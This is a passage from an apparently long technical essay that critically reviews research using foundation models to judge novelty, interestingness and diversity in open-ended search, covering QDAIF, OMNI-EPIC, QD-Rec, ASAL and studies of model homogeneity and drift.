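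GPT-4 both wrote and judged the poems. The grid had five genres, such as haiku and limerick, and five tones, such as happy and dark. Each of the 25 combinations could earn a quality rating from 1 to 10, so the maximum total score was 250. After 200 iterations, QDAIF reached 130. Rewriting the same seed poem each time reached 99, and asking for a new poem each time reached 76, but those two methods received no instructions about which genre or tone to aim for. Asking GPT-4 for a poem of a randomly chosen genre and tone each time did as well as a version of QDAIF with the same kind of guidance. Once people have named the 25 kinds of poem they want, asking for each of them may be enough.

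The human raters didn't score the poems, and some of GPT-4's labels were wrong. It classified one three-line poem as a romantic sonnet and rated it 7 out of 10. A sonnet has fourteen lines, so a program that counted lines would have caught the mistake.

### What people still chose, and what they left out

QDAIF automates the measuring, but the researchers still chose the topic, the axes, the labels at each end, the wording of the judge's questions and the edges of the cells. They also wrote the seeds to cover the range they wanted. For the opinions, they wrote one seed recommending vegetables, one expressing dislike of them and one expressing no view. The good result for the fixed prompt suggests that much of the variety came from these six sentences.

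The choice of axis can also push out something that nobody thought to ask for. In one run, the axis was whether the hero was the spy or the politician. The search filled every cell and scored 19.6 out of 20, the highest score among the five alternative axes that Bradley and colleagues tried. But many of the stories focused on the hero and neglected how the two characters interacted, and some left one of them out. The story at the politician's end of the axis, for example, is about an ambitious politician trying to win a rival's trust, and it has no spy. Bradley and colleagues point out that anyone writing about a spy and a politician would naturally care how the two interact. No axis measured the interaction, and the quality question covered only whether the story was good and included both characters.

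The story at the spy end of the axis follows a British agent who suspects the American president of being a double agent, and it finishes with the title and author of a real novel, John le Carré's *The Spy Who Came In From the Cold*. The judge gave it 0.99 for quality, although it was instructed to mark down stray titles. On another of the five axes, which ran from historical to science fiction, a story near the historical end also scored 0.99, but it has no clear historical setting and repeats one of the seed stories almost word for word.

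Variety can also appear along an axis that nobody named. In a small test on programs that sort a list, the axes were how easy the code was to read and whether it saved time or memory, but not which sorting method it used. When GPT-4 was asked directly for 100 solutions, it used bubble sort, a simple textbook method, in 95 of them. QDAIF used methods other than bubble sort in 53 of its 100 solutions, and about as many of its programs worked (77, against 78). But the QDAIF prompt told GPT-4 to rewrite each program with a different approach, so the variety may have come from that instruction and not from the grid.

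### When the search exploits the judge

Goodhart's law applies to this judge too. Over most of the score range, texts that the judge scored higher also got higher ratings from people. Between 0.995 and 1, this relationship disappeared, and in some cases people may have preferred texts with slightly lower scores. Bradley and colleagues suspect that the search had found phrases that raise the judge's score without improving the text.

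Removing the seeds made the problem much worse. Runs that started without seeds did about as well as before by the judge's scores, but by human ratings the quality-diversity score fell from 0.772 to 0.383 and average quality fell from 3.9 to 2.2. Some stories had stray titles, and some opinions repeated the phrase "Here is a random opinion piece".

Part of the problem was the quality question, which for the opinions asked only whether a text was about liking or disliking vegetables. One text that scored 0.99 says three times, with small additions, that the writer would rather eat vegetables than meat at a restaurant. The text is on topic, so the judge answered correctly. The question probably helps explain why QDAIF did so much worse than the fixed prompt on the opinions, since searching for a higher score meant searching for texts that were more obviously about vegetables.

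Bradley and colleagues also tried a simpler judge, which did worse still. They replaced the language model's answers with embeddings and scored each opinion by its similarity to the phrase "An opinion piece about eating vegetables and plant-based foods". The best-scoring texts became near-copies of the phrase. People rated the texts from these runs 1.7 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for texts from otherwise matching runs that used the language-model judge.

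All this happened under fairly light optimization pressure, since each run produced only 2,000 texts and the standard set-up never trained the writing model on the judge's verdicts. Bradley and colleagues suggest using several judges, hoping they have different blind spots, but models trained on similar text could easily share some.

### Letting a model propose the axes

After the story about the missing spy, an obvious next step is to ask a language model what people care about in a story and use its answers as axes. Bradley and colleagues propose this, but their experiment tests only whether a search can start using a new axis halfway through. They started with one axis, either genre or ending, and added the other after 1,000 of 2,000 iterations. Measured on both axes, the results were significantly better than those of a search that used one axis throughout, and close to those of a search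 that used both from the start. Replacing the first axis helped when the search switched from ending to genre, but not from genre to ending. The researchers chose both axes themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model would choose good ones.

Garrabé and colleagues did test this, with robots. Their system asks GPT-4o, in separate questions, which four moments in an attempt at a task matter and which four physical quantities to measure. For grasping a mug, the moments were the start, when the gripper first touched the mug, when the mug first left the table, and the end. The quantities were the gripper's position, its orientation, the mug's position, and whether the mug was touching the gripper or the floor. Pairing each moment with each quantity gives sixteen sets of axes. The program keeps a separate grid for each set and considers every new movement for all sixteen.

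Some of the sets must be nearly useless, since the mug's starting position presumably hardly varies. But one set, the gripper's position at first contact, is the same one the researchers had chosen by hand as the meaningful kind of variety for this task. The table shows the average number of cells each method filled when the researchers sorted its successful movements along their hand-written axes.

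| Task | Hand-written axes | One set from GPT-4o | Sixteen sets from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 5.8 | 140.5 | 375.5 |
| Open a drawer | 113.2 | 97.0 | 334.4 |
| Turn on a tap | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Slide a mug | 109.8 | 137.6 | 140.6 |

The last column has the best results on three tasks and ties on the tap, where every cell was already full. But those results come from sixteen sets of axes, compared with one, and the researchers didn't test sixteen hand-written sets, so the gain may come more from the number of axes than from who chose them. When each side used one set, GPT-4o's axes did better on two tasks, worse on one and equally well on one. That comparison doesn't isolate the choice of axes either, because GPT-4o also wrote the performance measure and the test for success in its runs.

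Garrabé and colleagues attribute the poor result for the hand-written axes to the early part of the search, when most attempts never touch the mug. The position of first contact describes finished grasps well, but it is little help at that stage. GPT-4o's axes tended to give many attempts a place in the archive, so the program had more to build on. The researchers expect the hand-written axes to overtake GPT-4o's on this measure over longer runs.

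So a model can propose axes that help a robot search, including one that an expert would choose. This takes knowledge of mugs and grippers, but hardly any knowledge of what people enjoy. People still decided which quantities the simulator would report. Neither experiment tests the harder question for stories, which is whether a model would have listed the interaction between the spy and the politician before anyone noticed that it was missing.

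### Learning axes from judgments of similarity

People often see that two things differ without being able to name the difference. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use this to learn axes that nobody has to put into words. A person sees three solutions and says which of the second and third is more like the first. The program describes each solution by a long list of measured features and learns to compress the list into a few numbers, which become the axes. If the person says that the second is closer, training reduces this quantity:

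loss = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

Here z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the compressed versions of the three solutions, D is the distance between two of them, and m is a fixed margin. Suppose m is 0.1, the second solution is 0.8 away from the first, and the third is 0.5 away from the first. These distances contradict the person's answer, and the loss is 0.4, so training moves the second closer to the first and the third further away. If the third were 1.2 away, the loss would be zero and nothing would change. As the archive fills with better solutions, the program collects new judgments about them, adjusts the axes and sorts the archive again.

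In two tests with known axes, one with a robot arm and one with a robot in a maze, the comparisons came from a formula instead of a person. The formula always rated the nearer position as more similar. For the arm, the search reached 77.3% of the possible cells at some point, compared with 79.5% for a search given the true axes and 63.2% for the best version of AURORA, which learns axes from the data alone. This is good evidence that the method can recover an axis from comparisons, but it isn't evidence about human judgment.

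The image test came closer. The program searched for varied pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, using similarity judgments from DreamSim, a model trained on human judgments of image similarity. For a bear in a national park, the learned axes followed the bear's size and how rocky or green the landscape was, although nobody had asked for either. In a blind study, 50 people judged these pictures more varied than the generator's best ordinary ones in 66.7% of their answers and less varied in 24.8%. They also preferred the more varied set in 58.4% of answers. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) reports a similar method that learns axes from people's answers and combines them with MAP-Elites. Its results matched what people wanted better than results from axes learned from data alone.

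A judgment of similarity is still narrower than a judgment of interest. Someone can see that one bear is larger than another without caring about the size of bears. Similarity judgments record what people notice, and the user has to hope that people also value those things. They also contain much less information about people than a language model's training text does.

### A search with no named axes

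*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) uses no axes. It recommends items to a particular person or company, such as books to a reader or takeover targets to Disney. Each recommendation pairs an item with a written reason for choosing it. The list of items is fixed, but the possible reasons are unlimited, so the search can keep producing new ones.

After writing a recommendation, the system uses embeddings to find the three most similar ones in the archive. A judge model reads all four, along with a profile of the recipient, and decides whether the new one is really different. If it is, the system adds it directly to the archive. If not, the judge compares it with its nearest neighbour, without being told which is new, and the system keeps the better one. The full system also learns which items to try next, favouring those that look promising or unlike anything in the archive.

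The full system beat simpler versions of itself on most of the tests in which a model judged quality. For Disney, the average quality was 2.91 out of 10, compared with 2.40 for the simplest version, and the archive held 214 recommendations instead of 85. Ishida and colleagues also used a human measure of quality, the star ratings that two Goodreads readers had given to children's books. On that measure the versions were almost indistinguishable, all averaging between 4.08 and 4.19 stars out of 5. This was to be expected in one reader's case, because each run tried 1,000 books from a list of about 1,100, so it made little difference which ones the program chose first.

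All versions did clearly better than two standard methods for picking varied recommendations, which scored at most 3.71 stars. But those methods were given none of the readers' ratings, while QD-Rec received the rating of every book it tried. The ratings are also for the books, not the reasons, so they can't show whether the readers would have found the reasons convincing or even different from one another. Only the judge assessed that, and to do it well, it needs to predict how a particular person would see two arguments. QD-Rec therefore relies on a model of humans more explicitly than QDAIF does.

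## OMNI-EPIC: a language model invents tasks and checks that they are new

In OMNI's main experiments, the judge sorted tasks from a list that people had written. *OMNI-EPIC*, by Faldor, Zhang, Cully and Clune, removes the list. (EPIC stands for "environments programmed in code".) One language model invents each task and writes both the simulated world and the code that decides whether a robot has succeeded. Another model then checks that the task is an interesting addition to the earlier ones. Without a list to limit the search, the results depend much more on the models' judgments of which tasks are worth doing. The long-term goal is "Darwin completeness", the ability to generate any possible learning environment.

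### How the system makes a task

The archive stores every task the robot has learned or failed to learn, as an English description with Python code. The robot is a simulated R2D2, the small droid from *Star Wars*, which can roll forward or backward, turn, jump or stay still. Each round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a task from the archive at random and uses embeddings to find similar ones: five that the robot learned and five that it failed.
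2. Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, reads these tasks and describes a new one. The prompt asks for a task that is interesting and that the robot could learn next. It rules out mazes and anything that involves grabbing, carrying or stacking.
3. The same model writes code for PyBullet, a physics simulator. The code builds the world, moves its parts, gives rewards and checks for success. If it crashes, the model sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
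4. GPT-4o, the judge, compares the new task with the ten most similar ones in the archive and decides whether it is interesting. If the answer is no, the program discards the task.
5. The robot trains on the task for two million time steps, which takes about an hour on two graphics cards. It starts with the skills learned on the most similar task already solved.
6. If the robot passes the success check, the task enters the archive as learned. If it doesn't, a model can revise the task, for example by simplifying the world. A task that the robot still can't learn enters the archive as failed.

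OMNI-EPIC needs the judge because Claude is given only a few old tasks at a time and might repeat one it wasn't given. Faldor and colleagues compare this to a researcher who gets an idea from a handful of papers and then searches the literature to see whether it is new.

The judge's prompt is more lenient than that comparison suggests. A task counts as interesting if it meets any one of five conditions: it is new compared with old tasks, it is creative or surprising, it is "fun or engaging to watch", it is not too easy for the robot, or it is "useful according to humans, making it worth learning". A near-copy of an old task could therefore pass because it is fun to watch. The conditions about fun and usefulness also rely on GPT-4o's model of what people find fun or useful.

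### A long run without training and short runs with it

Training is slow, so Faldor and colleagues skipped it in their longest run and assumed the robot learned every task. They started from three hand-written tasks: crossing a rainbow-coloured bridge with gaps, climbing stairs, and kicking a ball into a goal. The run lasted 200 iterations, not counting tasks whose code failed to run. On a map of the results, one region contains ball-kicking tasks, which gradually gain moving obstacles and targets. Another contains tasks about pushing or delivering objects, and a third contains tasks about crossing platforms and rough ground. The more elaborate tasks include dodgeball, clearing tables in a busy restaurant, rescuing a person from a two-storey building, and sorting debris on a construction site.

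Skipping the training also removed a check on whether the robot could do the tasks. The robot can't pick things up, and the prompt includes this limit, but the restaurant task calls for neatly stacked dishes, and another task requires the robot to lift and carry a ball. With training, the robot would presumably have failed at these tasks, and Claude would have received those failures as input. In this run every task counted as learned, so impossible tasks could become examples for later ones. The 200 tasks therefore show what the language model can invent, but the robot couldn't complete all of them.

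The researchers also did five shorter runs with real training. In the run they describe in most detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed 6, and the judge rejected 1 as uninteresting. The system adjusted the difficulty sensibly. After the robot had learned to cross a bridge with moving segments, Claude proposed one with both gaps and moving segments, and the robot learned that too. When the robot failed an obstacle course, Claude proposed another with fewer obstacles.

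To find out which parts of the system mattered, Faldor and colleagues repeated the short run with one part changed at a time.

| Version | Tasks learned |
|---|---|
| Full system | 16 |
| Claude sees random old tasks instead of similar ones | 5 |
| Claude doesn't see failed tasks | 7 |
| Prompt doesn't ask for learnable tasks | 0 |

These are single runs, so the exact numbers don't mean much. The last comparison also changes more than the label describes, because the altered prompt asks for rich environments with many diverse objects, which would make the tasks harder anyway. Still, asking only for interesting tasks evidently doesn't produce tasks that a robot can learn.

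The judge rejected only one of 23 tasks in the main short run, so if a model's sense of what is interesting shaped that run, it probably did so mostly at the second step, when Claude chose what to propose.

### Where the football and the restaurants came from

Many of the invented tasks come from human life. In the rescue task, the robot has to search eight rooms, find a person and lead them to the entrance. The person is a box half a metre wide and a metre tall, and physically the entrance is no better a place for it than the second floor. The task makes sense because people want to get each other out of dangerous buildings. Similarly, people care about a ball rolling between two posts when the posts are a goal.

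Not all of this came from the model's training data. A goal was one of the three seeds, and the prompt suggests taking ideas from real-world tasks and video games. Faldor and colleagues point out that the run produced moving platforms, buttons and levers although the seeds contained no moving parts. The buttons and levers are weak evidence that the model went beyond what it was given, because the prompt template for inventing tasks also has a place for sample programs, and the hand-written samples include a boat that crosses lava when the robot presses a button and a door that opens when the robot touches a lever.

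The simulator and the robot's body further narrowed the range of tasks. PyBullet simulates collisions between solid objects, and the R2D2 robot can only move, jump and push, so most of the tasks involve getting somewhere or moving something. With a different simulator, the same language model might have proposed tasks such as cooking or playing chess.

Much of the human meaning disappears when a task becomes code. In the construction-site program, the bulldozer is a sliding yellow box and the excavator is a ball moving in a circle. The program counts a brick as picked up once the robot touches it, and as placed in the bin once it touches the bin, which is a solid block. With different names, the same program could be about a warehouse or a harbour. So human purposes influenced which tasks the language model generated, but the robot would learn only about boxes and balls. It could end up with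 very little of a human model, even though the system that designed its training has an extensive one.

### Measuring variety and progress with similar models

The main comparison tests whether the archive and the request for interesting tasks make the results more varied. One control has no archive. The other keeps the archive but drops the judge and the prompt's request for interesting tasks, so the only remaining criterion is that the robot can learn the task. Since the second control removes the judge and the request together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

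To measure variety, Faldor and colleagues turn each task's description and code into an embedding, compress all the embeddings to two dimensions, lay a 50-by-50 grid over the result and count the filled cells. On the long runs, the full system filled significantly more cells than either control. But each version had only three runs. Even if the full system and a control were equally good, there would be a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs of the full system beat all three of the control, so the reported significance (p < 0.05) is borderline at best. The version without an archive may also have been a weak control. Claude ran at temperature 0, which makes a model give nearly the same answer each time it gets the same prompt. If the control used that setting too, little would have made its tasks differ.

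The measure also uses the same embedding model as the search. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small finds the similar tasks given to Claude and the judge, and later places the tasks on the grid. A search that avoids near neighbours in an embedding will tend to spread out in that embedding, whether or not a person would find the results more varied. Because the embedding reflects a task's wording, a task set on a construction site and one set in a harbour could land in different cells even if their programs were nearly the same.

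Faldor and colleagues measure OMNI-EPIC's progress with ANNECS-OMNI, which extends an older measure, ANNECS. ANNECS counts the new environments that a system has created and solved, excluding any that were too easy or too hard. ANNECS-OMNI counts only those that a foundation model also judges interesting compared with the tasks already solved. OMNI-EPIC's score kept rising throughout the runs, which they describe as a new record for open-ended algorithms.

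For OMNI-EPIC, ANNECS and ANNECS-OMNI gave identical results because the model judged every learned task interesting. This is unsurprising, since a judge had already used much the same question to approve each task before training. If GPT-4o wrongly judged kicking a ball at a slightly different angle to be interesting, a similar model would probably make the same mistake when counting progress. The extra condition can expose dull tasks from the control versions, but it is poor at detecting the full system's mistakes. The plain ANNECS count is better evidence for the system, because it involves no judgment of interest and OMNI-EPIC still scored significantly higher than both controls.

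In the one test that involved people, fifty participants watched videos of the robot, read the task descriptions and judged whether the robot had succeeded. Nobody asked them whether the tasks were interesting. Their judgments matched the automatic success check 72.7% of the time. Every count of solved tasks relies on this check, so the disagreements also affect how far those counts can be trusted.

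A measure from outside the loop would avoid some of this. Dai and colleagues tested AC/DC on benchmarks that played no part in inventing tasks or selecting models, and coverage on them grew as evolution continued. Such results can show that practice and selection on the invented tasks led to something useful elsewhere, but not that the tasks were interesting.

### Can a growing archive take the judge beyond human data?

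A judge trained on human writing might recognize only kinds of novelty that people have already written about. Faldor and colleagues concede that their system may be recreating environments from its training data. They argue that familiar environments would still be useful for training, report that they searched online and did not find the same ones, and say that longer runs might keep producing new ones. They also suggest that as the archive fills with discoveries, the generator and the judge could generalize well beyond human data, because each new decision starts from tasks that no person wrote. They leave this for future research.

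The first reply is right if the aim is a capable robot, since a familiar obstacle course can still teach it to jump. The online search is weaker evidence, because almost any detailed description of a restaurant with four tables and a 10-minute limit will be unique, even if the idea of clearing tables is old. The argument about the archive is more interesting because it describes how the system could go beyond its training data. People also build on earlier discoveries that would once have made no sense. But the judge is given only ten old tasks at a time, and the standard it applies, such as what people would find useful or fun, still comes from its training.

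#### Sameness in separate answers

One reason for doubt is that language models often repeat themselves. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They compared the answers with the same embedding model that OMNI-EPIC uses. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, on a scale where answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of the Qwen model wrote the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success.

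In the best-known example, models are asked for a metaphor about time, and most answers compare it to a river, while a smaller group compare it to a weaver. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, checked this with 15 newer models. The river appeared in 80.5% of 750 answers, confirming the repetition. But the weaver appeared in only 13.6%, behind the sculptor and the pickpocket, and many rarer comparisons also appeared. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

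Their more serious objection is that two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, which raises their baseline similarity even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. But neither study collected answers from people, which are needed to tell whether language models repeat themselves more than people do.

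The same criticism applies to OMNI-EPIC's measure of variety. Its task descriptions also share a format, with sections for rewards and success conditions. For the metaphors, compressing the embeddings to two dimensions kept only 25% to 41% of the variation between answers. If the loss is similar for robot tasks, two very different tasks could fall in the same cell of the grid. The grid may miss real differences between tasks as well as count superficial ones.

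The models in these studies answered each request without seeing their earlier answers. OMNI-EPIC's archive is meant to solve this problem by giving the model a record of what it has already done. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse, which suggests that the archive could help.

Language-model judges may have a weakness that is harder to fix with an archive. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each answer in a large set, and compared their ratings with those of language models. The models matched people less well on answers that were similar in overall quality but on which individual tastes differed. OMNI-EPIC's judge gives a single yes or no for everyone, so it may be least reliable on tasks that some people would love and others would find pointless.

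#### Drift in closed loops

Loops, in which each output becomes the next input, are closer to how OMNI-EPIC works. In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) connected an image generator to a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a sentence, the other model described the picture in at most 50 words, and the generator drew a new picture from that description. They ran the loop for 100 rounds from each of 100 varied starting sentences at seven levels of randomness, making 700 runs.

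One run began with a prime minister studying strategy documents before a military action. Later pictures showed people reading in a library, then a grander library, and finally a luxurious red room. Other runs ended in stormy lighthouses, Gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. Hintze and colleagues call the results "visual elevator music". Increasing the randomness made successive pictures differ more, but the runs still ended in much the same kinds of scenes. The pattern also appeared with all 16 combinations of four image generators and four models that describe images.

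They count 12 recurring motifs, but the exact number is less certain than the drift toward stock-photo scenes. The method they used sorts any set of descriptions into groups, then looks for the point where adding groups stops helping much. It gave more groups when applied to each level of randomness separately than when applied to all 700 runs together. Some of the groups are also very broad, such as landscapes and animals in dramatic lighting.

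According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, a news summary of the study, longer loops of up to 1,000 rounds also settled on generic motifs after about 100 rounds. Some suddenly switched to a different motif several hundred rounds later, but the new one was generic too.

Two language models talking to each other can get stuck in a similar way. In *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025), most conversations became repetitive within 25 turns, with each model copying the other's last line, but 15 did not.

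These loops lack the parts of OMNI-EPIC that are supposed to prevent drift. The image loop had no archive, no judge and no instruction to make anything new. Its models only had to describe and redraw a picture, and small losses at each step added up. Hintze and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty as one possible remedy. Their study is good evidence that models left to copy each other drift toward what is common in their training data, but it doesn't show that a loop with an archive and a novelty check would do the same.

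A filter may not be enough if it checks for the wrong thing. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) followed an older language model, LLaMA-2, over repeated generations of training on model-written text. The researchers estimated that without a filter, the language would complete 95% of its drift toward a narrower form by generation 17. Filtering for quality halved the rate of drift, which by the same formula moves that point to about generation 33. This shows that selection can slow a drift without stopping it, but the result applies only loosely to OMNI-EPIC, because the study didn't filter for newness and OMNI-EPIC doesn't retrain its language models on their own output.

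#### What later systems have tried

OMNI-EPIC's published runs are too short to settle the question. The longest ran for 200 iterations with models from 2024, while the image loops sometimes changed direction only after several hundred rounds. A better test would be to run the loop for thousands of tasks with current models, then mix early and late tasks and ask people which are interesting and new. If the late tasks were mostly more complicated restaurants and ball games, the archive would not have helped the judge get far beyond the early tasks. Herrmann and Schmidhuber wrote in May 2026 that it remains an open problem to build a system whose own inventions lead to continued progress.

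Two of OMNI-EPIC's creators have since worked on a narrower problem. In *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds*, Mitsides, Faldor and Cully (2026) argue that earlier systems produce environments that are individually new and learnable but don't build toward anything. Their system, DiCode, has the fixed goal of training an agent to play Craftax. A language model writes modified versions of the game with different maps, starting equipment or combat rules. It starts from levels that the agent solves at least half the time but whose existing variations the agent still mostly fails. The system chooses among these with p(1 − p), the same formula that made OMNI's filter unnecessary in Crafter.

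DiCode's agent scored 17% higher on average than the best earlier method's, and it won some late-game fights that earlier methods' agents never won. More capable language models also produced better curricula. A new level only has to run without errors to enter training, and no judge decides whether it is interesting. DiCode doesn't need such a judge because the designers of Craftax had already decided what the agent should achieve.

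## ASAL: image models decide which artificial worlds differ

Researchers in artificial life write simple rules for a simulated world, run them and look for anything lifelike, such as shapes that hold together, divide or flock. They usually have no fixed goal like mastering Craftax. The results are hard to predict from the rules, so the field has long relied on hunches about which rules to try. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) uses an image model instead of a person to watch the results. The method is called ASAL, short for Automated Search for Artificial Life.

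ASAL works with any family of simulations that a program can draw as a picture. One is Boids, in which 128 bird-like objects steer left or right depending on their neighbours. Another is the set of 262,144 "life-like" rules, under which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Conway's Game of Life is the best-known of these rules. Lenia is a smooth version of the Game of Life in which soft blobs drift and pulse.

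### How ASAL compares two worlds

The program runs a world, draws it and passes the picture to CLIP, a model trained on captioned images from the internet. CLIP turns pictures and sentences into embeddings, and its training brings each picture's embedding close to that of its caption. The similarity s of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

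Let θ stand for the settings that define a world, x(θ, T) for the embedding of its picture at time T, p(T) for the embedding of a prompt, and E for an average. Kumar and colleagues search in three ways:

- **Target:** find the θ that maximises E[s(x(θ, T), p(T))]. The world should look like what the prompt describes.
- **Open-endedness:** find the θ that minimises E[max s(x(θ, T), x(θ, T′))], where the maximum is over all earlier times T′. Each picture should differ from everything the world has shown before.
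- **Illumination:** find a set of worlds that minimises E[max s(x(θ, T), x(θ′, T))], where the maximum is over all other worlds θ′ in the set. Each world should differ from the one most like it.

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose a world's first two pictures have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The similarity of two embeddings of length 1 is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. A third picture at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.6 to the first picture and 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 to the second. Its nearest neighbour is the second picture, at a distance of 1 − 0.96 = 0.04, so it is hardly new. A third picture at (0, 1) would be 0.4 from its nearest neighbour. If the world went back to (1, 0), the distance would be zero, so a world that flickers between two pictures scores zero for every picture after the second.

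For illumination, the program keeps 8,192 worlds. In each round it adds 32 mutated copies, then removes the 32 least novel worlds one at a time, judging novelty by the average distance to the two nearest neighbours. Over 100,000 rounds it tries 3.2 million new worlds. This is essentially novelty search with distances measured in CLIP's embedding space, and it uses no grid or performance score. QDAIF needed someone to name axes such as horror and romance, whereas here every dimension of the embedding serves as an axis without anyone having to name it.

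### What the searches found

In Lenia, illumination produced many new forms that look like cells and bacteria under a microscope. In Boids, it rediscovered flocking and found groups that snake or circle. With the prompt "a caterpillar", the target search found caterpillar-like shapes in a world of particles that attract and repel each other, but only with at least 1,000 particles. In neural cellular automata, grids whose update rule is a small neural network, the prompts "one cell" and then "two cells" produced a rule that makes a cell copy itself.

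There are only 262,144 life-like rules, so Kumar and colleagues scored every one for open-endedness. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5%, which is encouraging because people had singled out this rule long before CLIP existed. But the top 5% includes about 13,000 rules, so the score alone would not have identified it.

Human choices still shaped these results. Kumar and colleagues picked simulations with strong visual elements, decided how to draw them and how long to run them, and centred the Lenia search on a pattern that Lenia's inventor had already found. Differences that don't appear in the drawings can't count. CLIP also receives only one still picture at a time, so it can't detect movement.

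### Captions, photographs or pixels

To find out how much the image model matters, Kumar and colleagues repeated the illumination of Lenia and Boids, replacing CLIP with either DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, or a simple comparison of pixels. They judged CLIP slightly better than DINOv2 at producing "human-aligned diversity", and both clearly better than the pixel comparison.

They reached this verdict by looking at the pictures themselves, with no ratings from outside viewers. The image models' lead over pixels is easy to believe, because moving a blob slightly to the left changes many pixels but almost nothing a person cares about. CLIP's small lead over DINOv2 is much less certain. Another of their comparisons is partly circular, because they plotted it in CLIP's own embedding space, which favors a search guided by CLIP. In that space, a life-like rule found with pixels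 soon settles down, while one found with CLIP keeps changing, even more than the Game of Life does.

Kumar and colleagues judge success by whether people would recognise the variety, even though nobody names an axis and two of the three searches use no prompt. They write that their approach leaves the subjective part of open-endedness to the embedding, which "embodies the observer". In the terms of Hughes and colleagues, choosing CLIP amounts to choosing what the observer pays attention to.

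### Human perception or human purpose?

DINOv2's good results suggest that some of this human-like ordering needs no language. The ordering may still depend on people, because people took the photographs and chose which ones to put online. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, separated some of these influences using DINOv3, the next model in the series. They trained three copies from scratch, each on 10 million images. One copy learned from everyday pictures (public Instagram posts, street views and the ImageNet collection), one from satellite images and one from microscope images of cells. They then measured how well each copy's internal activity predicted brain activity in people looking at photographs.

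Training made all three copies more brain-like, and everyday pictures had the largest effect. So a model can learn some human-like vision from images of things that human eyes never evolved to see. The extra benefit of everyday pictures may reflect what people choose to photograph, or the kinds of scene people normally see. The test also favoured the copy trained on everyday pictures, because the people in the scanner were looking at everyday scenes. A good next experiment would be to run ASAL with the cell or satellite copy and test whether people still recognise the variety when the image model wasn't trained on everyday pictures.

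ASAL seems to get mostly human perception from its image model, not a purpose that would make some outcomes better than others. The model's distances measure how different a caterpillar and a smear are, but not whether anyone would prefer the caterpillar. In the target search, the person who writes the prompt supplies the purpose. In *Semantic analysis of behavior in a DNA-functionalized molecular swarm* (2026), the researchers likewise supply the scientific question. They use CLIP to help describe videos of simulated protein filaments with DNA attached, and relate the swarm's behaviour to temperature.

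Still, human purposes probably affect the distances indirectly. People photograph what they care about and have words for the things they need to tell apart, so CLIP was trained on far more examples of dog breeds than of kinds of static. A search that uses CLIP will tend to collect differences that resemble the ones people already notice. This makes the results easier to understand, but the search could miss a form of life that CLIP represents much like noise. The method itself seems to need little knowledge of people. CLIP has learned something about them from its captions, but comparing two blobs hardly requires that knowledge, and DINOv2 was trained without captions.

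### Different pictures and interesting ones

Kumar and colleagues describe the worlds from the open-ended search as "persistently interesting to a human observer". This is a stronger claim than saying the worlds keep looking different, because something can do that without being interesting. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded*, Abdullahu and Grabner (2025) tested a model's judgments of interestingness directly by comparing GPT-4o's with those of paid online workers on 1,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr.

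When shown one photograph at a time, both the workers and GPT-4o called nearly every one interesting, so the researchers made 2,500 pairs and asked which photograph was more interesting. Five workers judged each pair, and at least four of them agreed on 56.3% of the pairs. GPT-4o judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the 36% of pairs for which it chose whichever photograph came second.

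| Pairs that GPT-4o judged consistently | Agreement with the majority of workers |
|---|---|
| All | 66.2% |
| At least four of five workers agreed | 73.8% |
| Workers split three to two | 56.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. Scoring the dropped pairs at 50% would bring the overall figure to about 60%. Some of the disagreement may also come from careless workers, who earned one cent per answer and gave reasons such as "NEAT". Even so, where the workers agreed, GPT-4o predicted their choices better than the number of comments on Flickr (68.0%) or a model trained to judge beauty (68.3%) did.

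Some of GPT-4o's disagreements with the workers were systematic. All five workers preferred a photograph of a bird to one of a metal insect, while GPT-4o consistently chose the insect and praised its craftsmanship. The researchers also told GPT-4o to answer as a man or a woman, from North America or Africa, and younger or older. After they removed the pairs where its answer depended on presentation order, 116 remained, and its choices on these were identical for every combination of traits. GPT-4o had one general taste and, at least with this prompt, no useful model of how people's tastes vary.

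Abdullahu and Grabner also trained a small model that multiplies each number in a photograph's CLIP embedding by a weight and adds up the results. After learning the weights from the workers' choices, the model correctly predicted 77.5% of their choices on new pairs. DINOv2 embeddings did slightly worse, the same order that Kumar and colleagues reported. So the embedding contains a lot of information about what people find interesting, but learning the right weights required people's choices. ASAL has no such weights and uses only distances, so a dull difference counts as much as an interesting one of the same size.

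### Asking models to choose as well as compare

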